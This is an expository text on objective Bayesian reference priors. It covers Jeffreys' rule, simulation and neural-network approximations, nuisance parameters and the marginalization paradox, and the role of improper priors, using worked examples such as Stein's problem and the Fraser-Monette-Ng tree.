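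On a continuous range, no number of tosses separates every value from its neighbours, and how finely the data can resolve the parameter starts to matter. In a regular model, the posterior after k repetitions is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√(kI(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. Its centre misses the true value by z standard deviations, and z² averages 1. The log posterior density at the true value is therefore about ½ log(kI(θ)/2π) − z²/2, and averaging gives

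log r_k(θ) ≈ log √I(θ) + ½ log(k/(2πe))

The last term is the same for every θ and cancels in the ratio, which leaves √I(θ), Jeffreys' prior. The square root appears because the height of a normal curve is inversely proportional to its standard deviation. Bernardo gave a heuristic argument for this result in 1979. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved it in 1994 under conditions that essentially guarantee a normal posterior in large samples.

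The same approximation, which Ghosh derives by a different route, shows what any other prior costs. When Jeffreys' prior is proper,

I_k(q) ≈ ½ log(k/(2πe)) + log ∫ √I(θ) dθ − KL(q ‖ Jeffreys)

Only the last term depends on the prior, so the shortfall equals the prior's divergence from Jeffreys' prior. For the coin, it is 0.145 nats for the flat prior on p and 0.338 nats for the flat prior on p². Jeffreys' prior is the unique maximiser, but both shortfalls are small compared with the several nats that a long run of tosses provides.

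The reference prior for a finite grid of parameter values does not approach the continuous reference prior as the grid becomes finer. If p can take a million equally spaced values, the reference prior gives them equal probability, which is nearly the flat prior on p. If p varies continuously, the reference prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). A fine grid with equal spacing in p² would lead to the flat prior on p² instead. Rounding the parameter before applying the definition therefore makes the prior depend on the choice of scale, a dependence that Jeffreys had removed. The result depends on whether the grid becomes fine before or after the number of repetitions becomes infinite, and the continuous definition is invariant because it refines the grid first.

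### Models whose data have a moving boundary

Jeffreys' rule does not apply when x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown limit θ. The reference formula handles this model in a few lines. Only the largest of k observations, t, carries information about θ. With h(θ) = 1, the posterior density is (k − 1)tᵏ⁻¹/θᵏ for θ above t. The ratio u = t/θ has a distribution free of θ, and in terms of u the log posterior is

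log(k − 1) + (k − 1) log u − log θ

So r_k(θ) is a constant divided by θ, and the reference prior is 1/θ. If the largest of ten observations is 100, the posterior gives 95% probability to limits between 100 and 135. The posterior always starts abruptly at t, so it never becomes normal, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/k, faster than the usual 1/√k.

In 1997, Subhashis Ghosal and Tapas Samanta found a general formula for the reference prior in models where the range of possible data only expands or only contracts as θ increases. Berger and colleagues report the formula as the absolute value of the average slope of the log-likelihood. That average is zero in regular models, but in this example it is −1/θ, so the prior is again 1/θ.

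Neither route covers data that are equally likely to fall anywhere between θ and θ², with θ greater than 1. Both boundaries move up together, so the range for one value of θ does not contain the range for another. Berger and colleagues derived the reference prior from their general formula:

(2θ − 1)/(θ(θ − 1)) × exp{ψ(2θ/(2θ − 1))}

where ψ is the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first factor is the absolute slope of the log-likelihood, so it is what the simpler formula would have given. The second falls from 1.53 when θ is close to 1 to 0.56 when θ is very large. Leaving it out would distort the relative weight of small and large values by a factor of up to e, about 2.7.

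### Computing the prior by simulation

Exact answers like this one are rare, but the formula for r_k also gives a numerical method. The analyst picks a moderately large k, a convenient prior h such as a constant, and a number m of data sets to simulate. For each value of θ at which the prior is wanted, the computer then does the following:

1. It simulates m data sets, each with k repetitions of the experiment, using θ as the true value.
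2. For each data set, it integrates the likelihood times h over the whole parameter range, which gives the constant needed to normalise the posterior.
3. It records the logarithm of the posterior density at θ.
4. It averages the m logarithms and takes the exponential.

The resulting heights are correct up to a common factor. Bernardo tested the method on the exponential rate, and Berger and colleagues applied it to the interval from θ to θ² and to a triangular distribution.

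| Model | Values of θ | k | m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential rate | 9 | 25 | 500 | close to the exact 1/θ |
| Uniform between θ and θ² | 9 | 500 | 1,000 | within four decimal places of the exact prior |
| Triangular with peak at θ | 13 | 2,000 | 2,500 | nearly identical to Beta(1/2, 1/2) |

For the second row, Berger and colleagues ran the simulation before they had the exact formula. The function 1/(θ − 1) fitted the nine points almost perfectly, so they guessed, wrongly, that it was the reference prior. If we scale both functions to agree at θ = 2, the exact prior is about 13% higher than the guess at θ = 1.1 and about 12% lower at θ = 10. Differences of this size are easy to overlook on a graph that is steep near θ = 1. The simulated values were accurate, but nine of them were not enough to identify the function.

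That history is a reason for caution about the reference prior for the triangular model, which still rests on simulation and a heuristic argument. The model's density rises linearly from zero at x = 0 to a peak at x = θ, then falls linearly to zero at x = 1. Berger and colleagues state that the Fisher information is negative, so that Jeffreys' prior does not exist, and they did not think the reference prior could feasibly be derived exactly. Their heuristic starts from an estimate of θ that is approximately normal with standard deviation √(θ(1 − θ)/k). If that estimate captures nearly all the information in a large sample, the reference prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which the simulation also suggests.

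The definition of the Fisher information as an average squared slope gives further support. The negative value comes from the second-derivative version, which misses a kink in the log-likelihood where θ equals x. The slope is −1/θ when x lies below θ, which happens with probability θ, and 1/(1 − θ) when x lies above it. Apart from the sign, these are the scores for one coin toss, with the same probabilities, so the information is again 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and its square root gives Beta(1/2, 1/2). One formula for Jeffreys' prior therefore fails for the triangular model, but the rule itself still works. The uniform models are better evidence that reference priors apply more widely than Jeffreys' rule.

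### Other measures of information

The definition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a different measure might have produced a different prior. Van Biesbroeck (2023), in *Generalized Mutual Information and Their Reference Priors under Csizar f-Divergence*, examines how much depends on this choice. The starting point is another way of writing the expected information:

I(q) = ∫ q(θ) KL(f(· | θ) ‖ m) dθ

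Here f(· | θ) is the distribution of the data when θ is true, and m is that distribution averaged over the prior. In this form, the information measures how much learning θ would change one's predictions of the data. In sensitivity analysis, engineers use similar averages, with many measures of difference besides Kullback–Leibler, to rank a computer model's inputs by their influence on its output.

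Van Biesbroeck puts a broad family of such measures in its place. The family includes the α-divergences, with α between 0 and 1, which form a path between the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one parameter and large k, the part of the information that depends on the prior is a positive multiple of

−∫ q(θ) [q(θ)/√I(θ)]^α dθ

The quantity in square brackets is constant when q is proportional to √I(θ). If it varies with θ, the integral is larger and the information smaller, so Jeffreys' prior maximises the information for every α in this range. The proof assumes that the log-likelihood curves downward everywhere and that its slope rarely takes extreme values. Van Biesbroeck calls these assumptions somewhat restrictive, though a normal model with unknown mean and known variance satisfies them.

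The formula also shows why the chi-square divergence behaves differently. It corresponds to an exponent of −1, which reduces the integral to ∫ √I(θ) dθ, and this is the same for every prior. The choice of prior then depends on much smaller terms that the main formula ignores. Van Biesbroeck cites a case in which these terms lead to the inverse of Jeffreys' prior. This agrees with Ghosh's result that a chi-square criterion leads away from Jeffreys' prior even with one parameter. So measures that don't use the logarithm can also lead to Jeffreys' prior, but a reasonable-looking measure can still lead to a different one.

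Restricting the class of allowed priors can also produce ties. Van Biesbroeck considers Beta priors with mean 2/3 for a coin and finds that two of them maximise the information with α = 1/2. The tie is possible because a mixture of two Beta distributions is generally not a Beta distribution. Van Biesbroeck suggests choosing the prior with the higher entropy, but that criterion is not part of the definition of a reference prior.

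### Approximation with neural networks

The simulation algorithm does not scale well. Nalisnick and Smyth (2017), in *Learning Approximately Objective Priors*, point out that the user has to choose the points at which to compute the prior, and that the integration takes a lot of computation even with few parameters. They instead take a family of distributions that a computer can sample from and adjust its settings to maximise a lower bound on the expected information. They applied this method to a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates data from a set of hidden variables. The reference prior they found for the hidden variables differed markedly from the usual standard normal distribution.

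Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy (2025), in *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks*, extend the method to several parameters and to α-divergences. Their network turns random numbers from a normal distribution (fifty in the main tests) into a value of θ. Changing the network's weights changes the distribution of θ, so training the network is a search for a prior. Each training step uses simulated data to estimate how changing the weights would affect the information, then moves the weights in the direction that increases it.

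One test used a four-sided die with unknown probabilities. Each observation consisted of ten rolls, and the training used ten observations at a time. Jeffreys' prior for this model is the four-category version of Beta(1/2, 1/2). The fitted prior resembled it but put too much weight near the extremes. The distance between samples from the fitted prior and samples from Jeffreys' prior was between 0.053 and 0.078, depending on α, compared with around 0.001 between two samples from Jeffreys' prior. The posteriors were much closer, with distances between 0.0005 and 0.0034.

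That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the posteriors used a hundred rolls, and with that much data even a noticeably different prior would have led to nearly the same posterior. The excess weight near the extremes may also be partly due to the finite training size, since for a single coin toss the maximising prior puts all its weight there. Baillie and colleagues recommend more repetitions to get closer to the limit, though this takes more computation.

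A harder test involved the probability that a structure fails in an earthquake of a given strength. The model has two unknowns: the strength at which the structure has an even chance of failing, and a spread parameter for how gradually the risk rises around that strength. With fifty simulated observations, the approximate posterior matched the target well for the first unknown but differed in the upper tail for the spread. This is because Jeffreys' prior falls off slowly for large spreads, in proportion to the inverse cube of the spread, while the network used here can only produce a prior whose tail falls off as fast as a normal curve. The likelihood cannot correct this mismatch, because it levels off at a positive constant as the spread grows. Baillie and colleagues acknowledge that the tail approximation and the algorithm's stability with deeper networks could be improved.

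A network that generates samples always represents a proper prior, which is awkward when the reference prior is improper. Baillie and colleagues therefore also maximise the information under constraints that force the solution to be proper. For the variance v of a normal distribution with known mean, Jeffreys' prior is 1/v. With α = 1/2, one of their constraints leads to the proper density

2v/(1 + v²)²

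This prior puts half its probability on variances below 1, whatever the units. An analyst who switches from metres to centimetres and applies the same formula gets a different posterior, whereas 1/v gives the same answer in both units. The constraint makes the prior proper by adding a preferred scale that was not in the model.

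## Several parameters: why one model can need several priors

Most models have more than one unknown. A physicist who measures a length several times usually knows neither the length nor the typical size of the instrument's errors, and needs a prior for both even if only the length matters. The length is then the parameter of interest, and the error size is a nuisance parameter. Jeffreys' rule has a version for several parameters, but it often gives poor results. Reference priors do better, but they depend on which quantity the analyst wants to know.

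### The determinant rule

With several parameters, each has its own score, the slope of the log-likelihood when that parameter alone changes. The Fisher information becomes a matrix I, and its entry in row i and column j is the average product of the scores for parameters i and j. Jeffreys' rule takes the square root of its determinant:

prior ∝ √det I

If relabelling the parameters multiplies small volumes by some factor, it divides the determinant by the square of that factor. The square root of the determinant is therefore divided by the factor itself. A density changes in the same way, so the rule is still invariant.

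For a normal sample with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix are the same as in the one-parameter models, 1/σ² for μ and 2/σ² for σ. The product of the two scores averages zero, so the off-diagonal entries are zero and the determinant is 2/σ⁴. The rule takes the square root, which gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². Jeffreys rejected this prior in favour of 1/σ, the product of the one-parameter priors for μ and σ.

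Berger and colleagues trace his objection to the posterior for μ. Under either prior, it is a Student t distribution, which looks like a normal curve with heavier tails that get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. The standard number of degrees of freedom is the sample size n minus one for each mean estimated from the data. The prior 1/σ gives the standard n − 1 degrees of freedom, but 1/σ² gives n.

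The discrepancy is largest with two measurements. If h is half the distance between them, the midpoint's error divided by h has a standard Cauchy distribution, whatever μ and σ are. An interval that extends c × h on either side of the midpoint therefore contains μ in a fraction (2/π) arctan c of experiments.

| Prior | 95% credible interval for μ | Coverage | Probability that a third measurement falls between the first two |
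|---|---|---|---|
| 1/σ | midpoint ± 12.7h | 95% | 1/3 |
| 1/σ² | midpoint ± 3.04h | 80% | 1/2 |

The comparison in the last column comes from Bernardo. The correct figure is 1/3, because each of three measurements from the same distribution is equally likely to be the middle one.

More data do not always fix the problem. Suppose a laboratory measures each of m objects twice with the same instrument. Each object has its own mean, but all share one σ. Jeffreys' rule gives the prior 1/σᵐ⁺¹, with an extra factor of 1/σ for each mean. As m grows, the posterior for σ² concentrates around half the true variance, whereas the prior 1/σ leads to the correct value. Ghosh lists this example, known as the Neyman-Scott problem, among the rule's failures with nuisance parameters.

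### Sums of squares and sparse tables

Even a flat prior on normal means can go badly wrong if the question combines many of them. Suppose an experiment measures each of n quantities μ₁, …, μₙ once, with normal errors of variance 1. Jeffreys' rule gives a flat prior, and for any single mean the result is sensible: the posterior for μᵢ is normal, with mean xᵢ and variance 1. In 1959, the statistician Charles Stein pointed out what happens to the sum of squares. Under this posterior, μᵢ² has mean xᵢ² + 1, so

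posterior mean of Σμᵢ² = Σxᵢ² + n

unbiased estimate of Σμᵢ² = Σxᵢ² − n

The unbiased estimate subtracts n because measurement error makes xᵢ² exceed μᵢ² by 1 on average. The posterior mean adds n instead, so it is too high by 2n. With 100 means all equal to 1, the true sum of squares is 100 and Σxᵢ² will be about 200. The posterior has a mean of about 300 and a standard deviation of about 32, so the true value is more than six standard deviations below the posterior mean.

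A flat prior gives each region a weight proportional to its volume. In n dimensions, the volume of a thin shell at distance r from the origin grows like rⁿ⁻¹. With 100 means, doubling the distance multiplies the shell's weight by 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A prior that is flat on each mean therefore very strongly favors a large sum of their squares. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, note that very wide normal priors give virtually the same wrong answer, even though they are proper.

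Their other example is a table with 1,000 categories, like a die with 1,000 faces and unknown probabilities. Jeffreys' prior is the 1,000-category version of Beta(1/2, 1/2). It affects the posterior like half an observation added to each face, or 500 in total. Suppose three rolls give face 240 twice and face 876 once. The posterior means are 2.5/503, or 0.005, for face 240 and 1.5/503, or 0.003, for face 876. Together, the two faces that came up get 0.8% of the probability, and the 998 faces that never came up share the rest. A flat prior is worse, because it adds a whole observation to every face. Adding nothing gives an improper posterior if any face has yet to appear.

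The examples show that Jeffreys' rule is unsafe as a general default for multiparameter problems. For two separate coins, however, it gives an independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for each, which Berger and colleagues endorse. So they overstate their case when they conclude, in the same paper, that they know of no multiparameter problem in which they would recommend the rule.

### The marginalization paradox

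In 1973, Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed that no single prior can be right for every quantity in a model. Finding one better prior for each model, such as 1/σ for the normal, therefore does not repair the rule.

Their argument applies to the ratio φ = μ/σ, the mean in units of the standard deviation. A change of units multiplies μ, σ and every measurement by the same factor, so it leaves φ unchanged. It also leaves the following summary of the data unchanged:

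t = Σxⱼ / √(Σxⱼ²)

The distribution of t depends only on φ, and under the prior 1/σ, the posterior for φ depends on the data only through t. Suppose one analyst combines the full data with the prior 1/σ and integrates out σ, while another sees only t and combines its likelihood with some prior on φ. Since t seems to contain all the relevant information, the second analyst should be able to reproduce the first's posterior by choosing the right prior on φ.

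No such prior exists. With w ranging from 0 to infinity, the two calculations give

posterior from the full data ∝ e^(−nφ²/2) ∫ wⁿ⁻² exp(−w²/2 + φtw) dw

likelihood from t ∝ e^(−nφ²/2) ∫ wⁿ⁻¹ exp(−w²/2 + φtw) dw

The powers of w differ by one. Dividing the first line by the second gives the prior the second analyst would need, which depends on t as well as φ. With two measurements, the required prior changes as follows:

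| Measurements | t | Prior density needed at φ = 1, relative to φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 1.52 |

A prior cannot change with the data, so an analysis that implies one that does has run into a marginalization paradox. *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) stresses that such paradoxes arise in ordinary problems of inference.

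A proper prior cannot produce the paradox, because both calculations would follow from one joint probability distribution. Lindqvist and Taraldsen (2017), in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions*, identify the step that fails for improper priors. In their example, two waiting times are exponentially distributed with rates θλ and λ, and θ is the parameter of interest. Let z be the second wait divided by the first. With a flat prior on λ, the posterior for θ given the full data contains the factor 1/(θ + z)³. Using z alone gives 1/(θ + z)² instead, as *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) derives.

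We expect the two posteriors to match because of a rule about conditioning. If the posterior given all the data depends only on z, it is also the posterior given z. This rule holds for probability distributions. For an improper distribution, it also requires that we can divide the possible values of z into countably many sets with finite mass, which is impossible here because every range of z has infinite mass. Lindqvist and Taraldsen's condition removes the contradiction, but it does not determine which posterior to report. Changing the prior on λ from flat to 1/λ is more useful in practice, because both calculations then give 1/(θ + z)².

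Another option is to follow the second analyst and put no prior on the nuisance parameter. Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals and Bayes factors*, proposes conditioning on a summary of the data whose distribution is known, or can be bounded, for each value of the parameter of interest. For μ/σ, t is such a summary. But the analyst has to find a suitable summary for each problem and loses whatever information it leaves out.

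### One parameter at a time

Bernardo has said that the marginalization paradoxes convinced him that objective priors needed new work. He recalled this in *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), a dialogue published with comments from other statisticians. Maximising the missing information about all the parameters jointly would not have solved the problem, because the result is often Jeffreys' determinant rule again. His algorithm instead breaks the problem into steps with one unknown each. For a parameter of interest θ and a nuisance parameter λ, the steps are:

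1. Hold θ fixed, so that λ is the only unknown, and find its reference prior π(λ | θ).
2. Average the likelihood over π(λ | θ). This integrates λ out and leaves a model p(x | θ) with θ as the only unknown.
3. Find the reference prior π(θ) for that model.
4. Multiply the two to get the joint prior, π(λ | θ)π(θ).

Bernardo illustrates the steps with a question he was asked in the Galápagos Islands. Zoologists examine 225 turtles on an isolated island and find that all of them differ from mainland turtles in the same way. How probable is it that every turtle on the island has this feature? The unknown is R, the number of turtles with the feature, which ranges from 0 to the population size N. If R itself is the parameter of interest, the reference prior is uniform. The posterior probability that R = N is then 226/(N + 1), or about 2% for a population of 10,000.

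The zoologists, however, want to know whether all the turtles have the feature, so the parameter of interest has only two values, yes and no. If the answer is no, step 1 makes R equally likely to be any number from 0 to N − 1. Step 3 then gives each answer probability 1/2. The posterior probability that all the turtles have the feature rises to 99.6%, although the sample, the model and the event are the same as before. The uniform prior on R gave that event a prior probability of 1 in 10,001, which few zoologists would accept as neutral.

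For continuous parameters in a regular model, the Fisher information matrix provides both priors. The conditional prior for λ is proportional to the square root of its diagonal entry in the matrix. For θ, let V be the θ entry on the diagonal of the inverse matrix. Divided by the sample size, V is approximately the variance of a good estimate of θ when λ is also unknown. Since V can depend on λ, the algorithm averages its logarithm:

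π(θ) ∝ exp{∫ π(λ | θ) log(1/√V) dλ}

The exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean. J. K. Ghosh (not the Ghosh who wrote *Objective Priors*) pointed out in his comment on Irony and Singpurwalla's dialogue that other principles lead to a harmonic or arithmetic mean instead. All three means gave the same prior in the models he had been able to check. He wondered whether the good results came from Bernardo's measure of information or from treating the parameters step by step.

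### Two priors for the normal model

The table applies these steps to a normal sample, first with μ as the parameter of interest and then with φ = μ/σ. σ is the nuisance parameter in both columns.

| Step | Interest in μ | Interest in φ = μ/σ |
|---|---|---|
| Information about σ with the other parameter fixed | 2/σ² | (2 + φ²)/σ² |
| Conditional prior for σ | 1/σ | 1/σ |
| V for the parameter of interest | σ² | 1 + φ²/2 |
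| Prior for the parameter of interest | constant | 1/√(1 + φ²/2) |
| Joint prior in terms of μ and σ | 1/σ | 1/(σ√(σ² + μ²/2)) |

The last entry includes a factor of 1/σ from converting φ to μ. If σ is the parameter of interest, the joint prior is again 1/σ, so the usual prior works for both the mean and the standard deviation.

The prior for φ also removes the paradox. The full data now give a posterior for φ proportional to p(t | φ)/√(1 + φ²/2), so an analyst who sees only t can reproduce it with the prior 1/√(1 + φ²/2). For every data set, the prior density needed at φ = 1 is 0.82 times the density at φ = 0.

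Choosing the prior for the quantity of interest also fixes the problem in Stein's example. The reference prior for the distance r from the origin is proportional to 1/rⁿ⁻¹, which exactly cancels the growth of the shells. With 100 means and Σxᵢ² = 200, the posterior for the sum of squares is centred near 100 instead of 300.

For the 1,000-faced die, the reference posterior for face i after n rolls is Beta(xᵢ + 1/2, n − xᵢ + 1/2), where xᵢ is the number of times the face came up. This is the same posterior as for a coin, with face i as heads and every other face as tails. Face 240, which came up in two of the three rolls, has a posterior mean of 0.625 instead of 0.005.

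### Orderings and bounded ranges

With several nuisance parameters, the analyst ranks all the parameters by importance. The algorithm finds a prior for the least important parameter with the others fixed, integrates that parameter out, and repeats until only the parameter of interest remains. Each ranking can give a different joint prior. For the die with m faces there are m! rankings, but every ranking that puts face i first gives the same posterior for the probability of face i. Bernardo says that the order of the nuisance parameters seldom affects the posterior for the parameter of interest.

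Applied work follows the same approach. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) uses a reference prior because the Jeffreys prior can become intractable with nuisance parameters. In its model, the reference prior is the same whichever group of parameters is ranked first. *The General Formulation of Loss-Based Priors for Parameter Spaces* (2026) does not use the missing-information criterion. It expresses the ranking as weights, which determine how much an analyst would lose by wrongly excluding values in each direction.

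If a conditional prior is improper, averaging the likelihood over it in step 2 does not give a valid model. The remedy is to restrict the parameters to a bounded range, where the conditional prior is proper, and let the range grow at the end. This restriction is harmless when μ is the parameter of interest. If σ lies between 1/K and K, the average of log(1/σ) is zero whatever μ is, so the prior for μ is constant for every K.

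The range chosen for the parameters can matter a great deal. Suppose an experiment measures two positive quantities α and β equally often, with normal errors of variance 1. The parameter of interest is their product, which might be the area of a field, and the nuisance parameter can be their ratio. If α and β both range from 0 to K, the algorithm leads to the prior √(α² + β²) as K grows. If the ratio instead ranges from 1/K to K for every value of the product, the prior becomes √(α² + β²)/(αβ). This second prior has infinite mass near α = 0, where the likelihood is positive, so the posterior is improper.

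Bernardo's rule is to choose the bounded range once, for the model's original parameters, and keep it for every question about that model. He acknowledged in the dialogue that the natural range is usually clear in a specific model but that there was still no general definition of it. Constructing a reference prior is therefore not fully automatic, because choosing the range still requires judgement.

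### Dawid's objection

Reference priors avoid the marginalization paradox by using different priors for different quantities. Dawid objected to this in his comment on the dialogue, because the resulting posteriors do not form a single probability distribution. In his example, Stein's model, the reference prior for the whole set of means is flat and leads to one posterior probability that Σμᵢ² is at most k, while the reference prior for Σμᵢ² leads to another. Treating the event itself as the parameter of interest would presumably give a third.

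With 100 means and Σxᵢ² = 200, the probability that Σμᵢ² is at most 150 is less than one in a million under the flat prior, but about 0.97 under the reference prior for the sum of squares. Dawid then imagined moving the boundary of the event very slightly, so that the sum of squares no longer determines whether the event occurs. That reference prior would then no longer apply, and the probability could jump even though the event had hardly changed. He questioned the use of a distribution for the means that cannot assign probabilities to arbitrary events.

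In the die example, taking each face's probability in turn as the parameter of interest gives reference posteriors whose means do not add up to 1, as the probabilities must. After the three rolls, the mean is 0.625 for face 240, 0.375 for face 876, and 0.5/4, or 0.125, for each of the other 998 faces, which makes a total of 125.75. Bernardo counts it as an advantage that the posterior for one face does not depend on how many others there are. But an analyst who knows that the die has 1,000 faces would hardly expect a face that has not appeared in three rolls to have a probability of 1/8.

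Bernardo replied that reference priors do not describe a person's beliefs, and that the objection would be devastating if they did. A reference posterior shows what one should conclude about a particular quantity if the prior had been minimally informative about it. Posteriors for different quantities start from different assumptions, so they need not agree. He granted that a decision needs a single prior. In that case, he would use the reference priors for several quantities to show what the chosen prior implies about each.

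The reply is consistent, and it suits a scientist who reports on one quantity chosen in advance. But someone betting on the next roll of the die needs probabilities that add up to 1, which the separate reference posteriors cannot provide. Readers also cannot safely combine published reference posteriors for different quantities, even when they come from the same data.

Dawid also doubted that reference priors always avoid marginalization paradoxes. Bernardo admitted there was no proof, but said nobody had found a counterexample in the 25 years since the paradoxes were discovered. J. K. Ghosh thought the results were satisfactory in every application so far, but called the criterion behind them "somewhat mysterious" because so few general theorems explained its success.

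### The search for one overall prior

Berger, Bernardo and Sun later explored three ways to find a single prior that gives acceptable answers to all the main questions about a model. A single prior is useful because predictions and decisions often involve every parameter at once, and a separate computation for each parameter is laborious. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) agrees that a single prior is desirable, since users otherwise have to switch priors whenever they change the question.

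The simplest case is a model in which all the natural parameters have the same reference prior, as μ and σ do. Another example is a two-stage experiment in which a gardener plants seeds, each seed germinates with probability p, and each seedling then flowers with probability q. Whether p or q is the parameter of interest, the reference prior is an independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) for each probability. Jeffreys' rule instead gives p a Beta(1, 1/2) prior. This prior favours high germination rates because they would produce more seedlings and so more information about q, an irrelevant factor that the reference prior leaves out.

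If the reference priors differ, one can choose a family of candidate priors and find the member whose posteriors come closest, on average, to the separate reference posteriors. For a die with m faces, the candidates add the same amount to each face's count. The best amount is about 0.8/m, which Berger and colleagues round to 1/m. The prior for the 1,000-faced die then counts as one observation in total instead of 500. After the three rolls, the posterior means are about 0.50 for face 240, 0.25 for face 876 and 1/4,000 for each of the others. These means add up to 1.

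They also applied this method to a normal sample with μ, σ and μ/σ all of interest. They considered powers of 1/σ as priors, and the best power was so close to 1 that they kept the usual prior, 1/σ. This prior produces the marginalization paradox for μ/σ, which is a serious objection in principle but makes little numerical difference in this model. In the simulated sample of two measurements that they plot, the posterior for μ/σ is close to the reference posterior, and with more than four measurements they could no longer see the difference.

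The remaining approach, a hierarchical one, treats the parameters as draws from a common distribution and finds a reference prior only for the unknown features of that distribution. In Stein's problem, the means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance τ², and the prior for τ² is 1/(1 + τ²). With 100 measurements and Σxᵢ² = 200, the estimate of τ² is about 1. The estimate of each mean then moves about halfway from xᵢ towards zero, and the posterior mean of the sum of squares is close to 100. A single prior gives reasonable answers about both the individual means and their sum of squares, but only by assuming that the means resemble one another. Bernardo had earlier pointed out that adding this assumption changes the model.

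None of these approaches works in general. The hierarchical approach needs a natural family of proper priors, and it failed badly when Berger and colleagues tried it with improper priors on a pair of correlated normal variables. The result of matching the separate reference posteriors depends on the choice of candidate priors, the weight given to each parameter and how the analyst parameterizes the model, so some of the arbitrariness that Jeffreys wanted to eliminate returns. In *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015), Berger and colleagues finally admitted to themselves that they "were not going to find the general solution". They recommend a common reference prior where one exists and a hierarchical model where one is natural. If neither is available, one of their suggestions is to try the geometric average of the separate reference priors.

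## Improper priors and the test of coverage

Many of the priors derived so far are improper, meaning that their total mass is infinite. Examples are the flat prior on a normal mean and 1/σ for a standard deviation. Bayes' theorem follows from the joint probability distribution of the parameter and the data, and an improper prior does not provide one. Gelman (2017), in *Don't say "improper prior." Say "non-generative model"*, points out that nobody can draw θ from a flat density on the whole line, so nobody can simulate data from the complete model. The formula for the posterior still gives a proper distribution whenever the integral in its denominator is finite, but that alone is no reason to trust the result.

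### Posteriors as limits

In his dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla, Bernardo said that improper priors are limits of proper priors and are not themselves probability distributions. In his view, they arise only because unbounded ranges are mathematically convenient. A real length, for example, has some upper bound, but it is hard to say what that bound is. If every very large bound leads to nearly the same posterior, the analyst can leave the bound out.

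To check this, cut the improper prior down to a bounded range R, rescale it to total probability 1, and compute the posterior. On R, this truncated posterior is the formal posterior, the one from the full improper prior, divided by the formal posterior probability of R. The log ratio of the two densities is therefore constant, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL = −log(formal posterior probability of R)

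As R grows to cover the whole parameter space, the probability approaches 1 and the divergence approaches zero. For a normal measurement of 3 with standard deviation 1 and a flat prior, the divergence is 0.023 nats if R runs from −5 to 5 and practically zero if it runs from −10 to 10. Berger and colleagues prove that the divergence approaches zero in any model, for every data set with a proper formal posterior.

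The result is almost too general, because it would justify virtually any improper prior. It also does not show where the approximating priors put their probability. Bioche and Druilhet (2013), in *Approximation of improper priors*, show that every improper prior is a limit of proper ones, but that the probability these give to any fixed bounded set shrinks to zero. A flat prior from −1,000 to 1,000 puts only 1% of its probability between −10 and 10, so anyone who believed it would be nearly sure that the parameter was far from zero. This does no harm for a normal mean, but in other models the probability near the boundary still affects the results in the limit.

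### A tree on which the limit misleads

Fraser, Monette and Ng published such a model in 1985. The parameter θ is a positive whole number, and these numbers are arranged in a family tree. The parent of θ is θ/2, rounded down if necessary, except that 1 is its own parent. The children of θ are 2θ and 2θ + 1. For example, the parent of 5 is 2, and its children are 10 and 11. The experiment yields one number x, which is the parent or one of the two children of θ, each with probability 1/3.

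Suppose x = 5. Then θ must be 2, 10 or 11, and the likelihood is 1/3 for each. A flat prior gives each a posterior probability of 1/3, so the posterior probability that θ is a child of x is 2/3. This probability is the same for every x. But for any fixed θ above 1, the experiment produces the parent of θ with probability 1/3, so the set {2x, 2x + 1} has a coverage of only 1/3. For θ = 1 the coverage is zero.

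No proper prior could lead to this result. With a proper prior, averaging the posterior probability over the data gives the overall probability that the set contains θ, and so does averaging the coverage over the prior. The two averages must therefore be equal, but here one would be 2/3 and the other at most 1/3. Statisticians call this kind of conflict strong inconsistency.

The limiting argument nevertheless applies to the flat prior. If we restrict θ to the numbers from 1 to N, any given x eventually has exactly the same posterior as before. For large N, the calculation comes out as follows:

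| Data | Probability of such data | θ is a child of x, prior flat up to N | θ is a child of x, prior flat on all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x up to N/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| x above N/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Average over data | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If x is above N/2, its children lie beyond N, so θ must be its parent. Any particular x stops being affected once N is large enough, but half the probability always remains on affected data, because about half the members of a growing tree are always in the youngest generation. For those data, the divergence between the two posteriors is log 3. The average over all data is therefore ½ log 3, or about 0.55 nats, however large N is. Berger and colleagues give the limit as log 3, which is the divergence for the affected data alone, but their point that the average does not go to zero holds with either value.

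They also report that the prior 1/θ fixes the problem in this example. For x = 10, the possible values of θ are 5, 20 and 21, with prior weights 0.200, 0.050 and 0.048. The children now have a posterior probability of 0.33, close to their coverage. The flat prior gives each generation twice the mass of the one before, whereas 1/θ gives all generations roughly equal mass, so the youngest generation's share shrinks as the tree grows. When N is one million, about 6% of the probability falls on affected data, and the average divergence is about 0.03 nats.

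The statistician Joshi argued that the example refutes the likelihood principle, because the likelihood is equal at three values of θ and so favours none of them. *A Likelihood Paradox* (1991) strengthens the example but disputes that conclusion. Replacing the flat prior with 1/θ fixes the problem without changing anything else, which suggests that the flat prior is at fault.

### Permissible priors

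Berger and colleagues turned this diagnosis into a requirement. A positive, continuous prior is permissible for a model if it meets two conditions:

- The posterior is proper for every possible data set.
- For some sequence of growing bounded ranges, the divergence between the truncated and the formal posterior goes to zero when averaged over the data that the truncated prior predicts.

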